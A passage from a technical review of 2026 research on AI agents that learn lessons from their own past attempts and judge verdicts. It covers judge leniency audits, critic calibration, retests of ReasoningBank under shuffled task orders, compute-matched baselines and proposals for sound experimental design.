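Many systems give the agent a lesson without the trajectory behind it, so the agent can't check whether the lesson is sound. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) links each lesson to a summary of the attempt and to the full trajectory. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, or when an action fails.

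Across eight test sets, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone, and 90.2 with the links. The gain from the links is only about 1.9 standard errors, but the agent scored higher with them on all eight sets. The links also reduced the harm from bad lessons. Among tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links.

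In one example from PlanCraft, a test based on crafting in Minecraft, a lesson from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent followed a link to the trajectory of the successful attempt, saw that the method worked, and completed the task. With the same lessons but no links, it followed the incorrect lesson and failed.

In the three text-based environments, the agent opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. The advantage over lessons alone was 10.4 points when the agent opened a source because of a problem, such as a blocked action or a doubtful lesson, and 3.7 points when it opened one without such a problem. But runs in which the agent opened no source also did better than runs with lessons alone. The agent reported using fewer lessons in those runs, so some of the improvement may come from the instruction to question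 lessons.

Lee and colleagues built their memories from true outcomes, so nobody has shown how well the links protect against wrong verdicts. The links should help when the trajectory contains signs of the mistake, but the trajectory won't show the duplicate dinner if the agent never looked at the calendar again. The instruction to check lessons from failed attempts also wouldn't apply to a failure labelled as a success.

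### Giving the judge a memory

A judge can also learn from its own past errors. In *Critic Experience Bank* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model called the critic estimates, before each action, the probability that the action will advance the task. After the attempt, a model rereads the whole trajectory and labels each action as productive or unproductive, by majority vote over five readings. The system stores these labels with the critic's original estimates. Before the critic judges a new action, it sees the two most similar productive actions and the two most similar unproductive ones, with its original estimate for each.

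On recorded web tasks from Mind2Web, with GPT-5.4 as the critic, filling the bank with the model's own labels reduced the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of correct actions from 0.318 to 0.176. True labels would have reduced it to 0.169, so the model's own labels achieved 95% of the improvement possible with true labels. On phone tasks, they achieved 61%.

The critic became less overconfident, but it hardly got better at telling good actions from bad ones. Given one of each, it rated the good one higher about 67% of the time without the bank and 70% with it. Only 19.4% of the actions counted as correct, so a critic could close most of the confidence gap just by lowering all its estimates. Even with the bank, the critic's mean squared error was 0.206, higher than the 0.156 it would have got by estimating 0.194 for every action.

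That result depends on strict labels, which counted any action that differed from the recorded one as wrong. When GPT-5.4 relabelled the actions and accepted reasonable alternatives, the critic ranked such pairs correctly about 84% of the time, and its squared error was 0.159, lower than the 0.217 from a constant estimate. GPT-5.4 had also labelled the actions in the bank, so the two sets of labels may share errors. But a Qwen critic with its own labels did almost as well when scored against GPT-5.4's labels, which suggests that shared errors aren't the main explanation.

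Zeng and colleagues tested the critic on single actions. It is still unknown whether the same kind of memory would improve verdicts on whole attempts, or the guidelines written from them.

### Which verdicts should people check?

A small human audit can measure a judge's leniency. A reviewer takes a random sample of attempts, decides which ones failed, and counts how many of those the judge approved. To estimate a leniency of *ℓ* to within *d*, with 95% confidence, the number of failures needed is about

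1.96² · *ℓ*(1 − *ℓ*) / *d*²

| True leniency | Failures needed, within 10 points | Failures needed, within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 | 139 |
| 0.3 | 81 | 323 |
| 0.5 | 97 | 385 |

Since nobody knows the leniency in advance, a safe plan is to find 97 failures. The reviewer has to check more than 97 attempts, because some will be successes. If the agent fails half the time, the reviewer needs to check about 194 attempts, and if it fails a fifth of the time, about 485. The reviewer would have to check about 188 of ERL's 244 source attempts, so it would be simpler to check them all.

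Checking 97 randomly chosen approvals is enough to estimate, to within ten percentage points, what share of the stored "successes" are wrong. This doesn't measure the judge's leniency, because it leaves out the failures that the judge caught. A judge may also be strict about one kind of task and lenient about another, which an overall figure would hide, so each kind needs its own sample. An operator should repeat the audit when the agent improves, since the judges of coding agents described earlier were more lenient towards more capable agents.

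Reviewers miss mistakes too, as the annotators did in the tests by Rosset and colleagues. A reviewer could therefore judge each attempt before looking at any evidence the system has collected.

Checking a random sample of verdicts wastes effort when the aim is to fix the memory bank rather than to measure the judge. The value of checking a verdict depends on how likely it is to be wrong, how often the agent will use the resulting memory, and how much harm a wrong memory does each time. If the harm per use is the same, a memory with a 15% chance of being wrong that the agent will use ten times should be checked before one with a 40% chance that it will use once. Use can be very uneven, as with the spreadsheet rule that an agent cited on all 50 test tasks. Approvals that no automatic check has flagged are good candidates for review, because the system can mark down the flagged ones without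 help.

The judge's own confidence is a weaker guide. Zeng and colleagues simulated a perfect reviewer who corrected the three least confident actions in each Mind2Web task. This raised the share of tasks with every action correct from 2.1% to 23.7%. A reviewer who knew which actions were wrong would have raised it to 34.9%. But the share still reached 20.7% when the three actions were chosen by how predictable their wording was to the model, a measure that ranked actions worse than chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting three actions per task, however they were chosen.

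A reviewer who checks only low-confidence verdicts will also miss the mistakes that the judge makes with high confidence. A judge that sees the new dinner in the calendar and no error message may confidently approve the attempt every time. The reviewer should therefore also check some verdicts chosen at random, which are needed anyway to estimate the judge's leniency.

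## Do the gains survive fairer tests?

More reliable verdicts help only if the lessons drawn from them improve the agent. On web-browsing benchmarks, repeated tests have found little or no benefit from such lessons, even when the system received true outcomes instead of a judge's verdicts. Several recent experiments found larger gains where the agent had more to learn about its environment.

### ReasoningBank with true outcomes

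Ye and colleagues retested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory on WebArena, VisualWebArena (whose tasks involve images) and SCUBA (tasks in customer-management software). They replaced the judge with each benchmark's own checker, so every verdict matched the result used for scoring. GPT-5-mini acted as the agent and also wrote the lessons, and they ran each condition three times.

Without memory, this agent solved 55.3% of the WebArena tasks used in the original ReasoningBank evaluation, slightly more than the 53.9% ReasoningBank had reached there with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On all 812 WebArena tasks, adding ReasoningBank raised the agent's success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%. If memory made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time (p = 0.23). With six runs each with and without ReasoningBank, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07, so there may be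 a small real benefit. On all three benchmarks, the agent scored slightly lower with Agent Workflow Memory than without memory.

All of these runs used the benchmark's default task order. Ye and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the tasks in two random orders:

| Task order | WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | WebArena, ReasoningBank | VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank |
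|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.8% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Default | 54.1% | 56.3% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| First shuffle | 49.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
| Second shuffle | 49.8% | 50.7% | 52.9% | 56.4% |

When the tasks came in random order, ReasoningBank went from a gain of 1.5 points to an average loss of 4.5 on WebArena, but it did no worse on VisualWebArena.

The likely reason is that WebArena's default order runs roughly from easy to hard. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the early tasks and fewer than 40% of those after number 150. The benchmark's developers probably started with simple tasks and added harder ones later. An agent that follows this order fills its memory bank with lessons from successes before it reaches the difficult tasks, but users of a deployed agent won't sort their requests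 by difficulty.

The agent without memory has only one set of WebArena scores, which serves as the comparison for every task order. This is fair if tasks don't affect each other, but some WebArena tasks post messages or edit products. If those changes persist, a new order could make tasks harder for any agent. Running the agent without memory in a shuffled order would show whether this happened. Tests with other models also showed losses, but smaller ones. In the first shuffled order, ReasoningBank scored 3.6 points below no memory with GPT-OSS-120B and about one point below with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

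### How much do results vary between runs?

In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more from run to run with memory than without it. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, for example, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Ye and colleagues attribute this to luck accumulating, because a chance success adds a lesson that changes later attempts, which then produce more lessons.

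That may be right, but three runs give only a rough estimate of variation. Even if memory had no effect on variation, the standard deviation of three runs with memory would be more than twice that of three runs without it about 20% of the time. When Ye and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with no memory on three models, variation was higher with ReasoningBank in only 20 of 36 cases. But the variation is large either way. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ReasoningBank's best and worst runs on GitLab were 9.4 points apart, so a single run could show a big improvement or a big loss.

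### What the lessons were missing

Ye and colleagues read many of the stored lessons and found advice that the agent couldn't follow. ReasoningBank's prompt for writing lessons doesn't describe what the agent can do. The agent could only operate a browser, but it kept storing and retrieving advice to use programming interfaces. It also stored advice to ask the user for confirmation, although no user was there to answer.

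In another case, a user of the shopping site wanted to see something that could help with teeth grinding. The checker tested for a page showing a mouth guard. The agent gave general health advice without looking at the shop, and the checker correctly marked this as a failure. But the agent's lesson repeated its misunderstanding of the task, saying to ask for a patient's symptoms and dental history before giving medical guidance.

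The researchers gave the model that writes the lessons three kinds of extra information:

- the checker's criteria, with the result for each one
- error messages from clicks and typing that had failed
- a revised prompt that ruled out programming interfaces, outside websites and requests for confirmation, and asked for site navigation and reusable procedures

With all three, ReasoningBank rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. Ye and colleagues calculate that this recovers 31% of the loss from shuffling. It is about 44% of the shortfall from the score without memory. The agent still did worse than it would have with no memory, even though it had received the checker's criteria, which partly reveal the correct answer and so provide more than any judge's verdict could.

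Perfect verdicts therefore did not guarantee improvement. WebArena's checker makes mistakes, but it also decides the final score, so no judge could have given verdicts that fitted this test better. Ye and colleagues didn't run the same agent with its own verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant. But in some settings even perfect verdicts bring hardly any gain, so it isn't useful to ask what share of the gain survives imperfect judgement.

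### The same budget without memory

Memory also takes computation that the agent could use on the task itself. Hajimiri and colleagues compared three memory systems (Agent Workflow Memory, Agent Skill Induction and ReasoningBank) with a plain agent on four WebArena sites. Each memory system used its own judge and was limited to 10 steps per task. The plain agent had no memory but could take 15 steps, and a simple program removed duplicated text from the pages it read. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs, with the total tokens per task in brackets.

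| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, 15 steps | 44.8% (74,000) | 32.7% (90,000) | 42.1% (96,000) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3% (99,000) | 27.0% (89,000) | 38.0% (115,000) |
| Agent Skill Induction | 41.0% (107,000) | 29.0% (100,000) | 40.2% (126,000) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (83,000) | 24.6% (81,000) | 37.0% (102,000) |

The plain agent did best with all three models. With Gemini and Qwen it also used the fewest tokens.

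The three systems used only roughly equal numbers of tokens, because Hajimiri and colleagues could not fix token use in advance and controlled the number of steps instead. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used about 11% more tokens than ReasoningBank, so the extra tokens may explain part of its lead there.

The extra steps don't explain the whole result. Hajimiri and colleagues also tested the plain agent with 10 steps and unpruned pages, using Gemini. Its success rate, weighted by the number of tasks on each site, was 41.4%, with about 73,000 tokens per task. That rate is higher than those of ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, and about level with Agent Skill Induction's. With 15 steps and unpruned pages, the plain agent reached 45.4% and used almost exactly as many tokens as ReasoningBank. Unlike the other two systems, which shared the plain agent's code, ReasoningBank ran on its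 own code, with different prompts and a more random choice of words, so its shortfall may not be entirely due to memory.

On WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software, the plain agent and ReasoningBank both scored 55.6% with Qwen. The plain agent used 109,000 tokens per task and ReasoningBank 120,000. With 99 attempts per system, the standard error of each score is about five points, so either system could still be better by a fairly large margin.

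### When there is something to remember

WebArena tasks offer little opportunity for memory to help, because they are mostly self-contained and modern models can already use online shops and discussion forums. Hajimiri and colleagues expect memory to be more useful where later tasks depend on earlier ones, where tasks are more alike, or where an agent works in the same environment for longer.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 new text-based games whose rules the agent must discover. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not, so general knowledge about offices is misleading. An agent plays each game five or ten times in a row, and the researchers repeated this sequence three times. The table gives the average normalised score across all episodes.

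| What the agent carries from one episode to the next | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | 36.6 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 37.0 | 37.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.1 | 45.3 |
| Reflexion | 40.4 | 48.8 |
| Full records of earlier episodes | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| EvoTest | 48.0 | 51.3 |

After each episode, EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and the program that keeps track of the game. Agents scored higher with every kind of memory tested than with none, and ReasoningBank added more than eight points for both models. Memory can help current models when they return repeatedly to an unfamiliar environment.

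Simply keeping the full records worked about as well as the best method with Kimi K3 and better than ReasoningBank with both models. Li and colleagues suggest that a record keeps the evidence available, while a written rule can turn a hasty conclusion into something the agent no longer questions. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, EvoTest saw one combination fail and added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. (The result is the opposite of what Allard and colleagues found on Gaia2, where written guidelines beat raw trajectories. Their test tasks involved different users' phones, whereas half of these games repeat exactly.)

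The agents found it harder to apply what they had learned when the characters or layout changed between episodes and only the rules stayed the same. The average improvement per episode fell from 4.9 points to 2.2 with Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 4.1 to 3.5 with Opus 5.

These games return a score after every episode, so the results show the value of memory when the outcome signal is reliable, not whether an agent could have learned as much from its own verdicts. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has a similar limitation. It contains 120 professional tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another, which should favour memory. But it mainly compares a single submission with a second attempt after detailed feedback. The second attempt raised the share of completed assignments by a median of 5.3 points, but this gain doesn't measure the benefit of remembering earlier work.

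### Gains without true outcomes

Edy and colleagues provide the best recent evidence for learning without environment reward. In their system, Daedalus, one agent explores the environment, invents a practice task and writes down the conditions for success. A second agent attempts the task, and a judge checks the trajectory against those conditions. After a failure, a model writes or revises a guideline and the agent tries again. The system keeps the guideline only if the judge then passes three attempts in a row before the agent has failed eight times in total.

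Over five test runs, the resulting memory bank raised average success on AppWorld from 44.3% to 60.2%, on the retail tasks of τ²-bench from 57.5% to 67.5%, and on AutomationBench from 31.7% to 36.0%. The AppWorld gain is more than ten times its standard error, but the AutomationBench gain is only slightly larger than its standard error. The agent cost no more to run on AppWorld with the guidelines than without them, because it finished in fewer turns. Building the bank cost $110, as much as running the agent on about 5,800 AppWorld tasks.

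The judge was unusually accurate. On AppWorld, 94.3% of the attempts it approved had succeeded, and it approved 84.6% of the attempts that succeeded. If the agent succeeded at its usual rate in this check, leniency was about 4% and J about 0.8. The judge had a list of explicit conditions to check, which is easier than working out from a user's request what counts as success.

The three-in-a-row rule is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a guideline is useless and the agent has a probability *q* of passing each attempt anyway. After its first failure it gets up to seven chances to start a winning streak, so the probability that the system accepts the guideline is

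1 − (1 − *q*³)⁷

This is 17% when *q* is 0.3 and 61% when *q* is 0.5. The rule therefore filters well only on tasks the agent usually fails. Most of the gain on AppWorld didn't depend on the rule. Guidelines written from practice attempts without retesting raised success to 54.5%, and adding the retests raised it to 59.0%, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors.

These standard errors, like those in the ERL rerun, leave out the variation between memory banks. The results can also depend heavily on the environment. When Edy and colleagues tested ReasoningBank with a model as judge, it gained 3.7 points on AppWorld and 6.5 on τ²-bench, but lost 12.6 on AutomationBench.

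Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, found that an agent's verdicts on its own attempts can be more useful for retrying a task than for writing lessons. Their agent, running on GPT-5.5, reads the public rules of its environment and writes its own criteria for judging attempts. After each attempt, it checks the environment's final state. It retries once if it judges the attempt a failure, then submits whichever attempt it rates higher, and it also stores lessons. In five matched repeats on τ²-bench and AppWorld, it scored 6.0 points above the plain agent (95% interval −0.3 to +12.3).

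In a separate set of five repeats, the full system scored 89.5% and the plain agent 81.7%. When Asgari and colleagues removed the second attempt but kept the memory, the score fell by 7.8 points, to the plain agent's level. Removing the memory lowered the score by 6.4 points on average, but the effect varied so much that its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of 5. The system also used more computation than the plain agent, so the result is open to the same objection Hajimiri and colleagues raised.

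Results are less encouraging when the same methods are tested on many kinds of tasks. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods with three models on six benchmarks, using three random task orders and giving the agents no true outcomes. Some combinations raised scores and others lowered them, and no method was best throughout. With GPT-5.4, the plain agent averaged 45.8% and ReasoningBank between 44.2% and 45.4%. A-Mem, which stores linked notes, had the highest average of the memory methods with that model, at 50.4%. But nearly all of its gain came from one benchmark of 50 tasks, where its score had a standard deviation of 21.6 points across the three orders.

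A small gain also makes it hard to tell whether accurate verdicts matter. *EATS* (2026) found that a medical agent did about as well with a memory it had scored itself as with one scored against the correct answers. But the self-scored memory raised accuracy only from 64.0% to 65.2%, which leaves little room for better scoring to show an advantage.

### What a sound test has to report

To find out how well an agent learns from its own verdicts, researchers need at least four conditions with the same model and tasks:

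1. no memory, with as many tokens per task as the learning agent uses in total
2. memory built from the agent's own verdicts
3. memory built from true outcomes
4. memory built from random verdicts that approve the same share of attempts

The agent's judgement contributes the difference in performance between using its own verdicts and using random ones. Comparing its own verdicts with true outcomes in the same way shows how much its mistakes reduce performance. The token count has to include judging outcomes, writing lessons and retrieving them.

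Each repeat should build a new memory bank from a new task order. *PATH-Bench* (2026) measures the effect of order by giving an agent the same task after different histories. Smaller gains need more repeats to detect. The p-values that Ye and colleagues report imply that their WebArena scores had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between runs. With that much variation, the formula from Zeng and colleagues gives about 12 runs with memory and 12 without to detect a gain of 1.4 points four times out of five. The 24 runs would cost about $600, plus a little for the memory, at the roughly $25 a run that Ye and colleagues give for their agent without memory.

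The report should also give the judge's leniency and sensitivity, measured against human labels for each kind of task, early and late in learning.

Finally, an average can hide tasks that the agent used to solve and now fails. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests each new lesson on other cases, including some the agent has already solved, and finds that improving on the task a lesson came from is not enough for stable learning. On WebArena in the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points overall, but it gained 7.0 points on the shopping site and lost 4.6 on map tasks.
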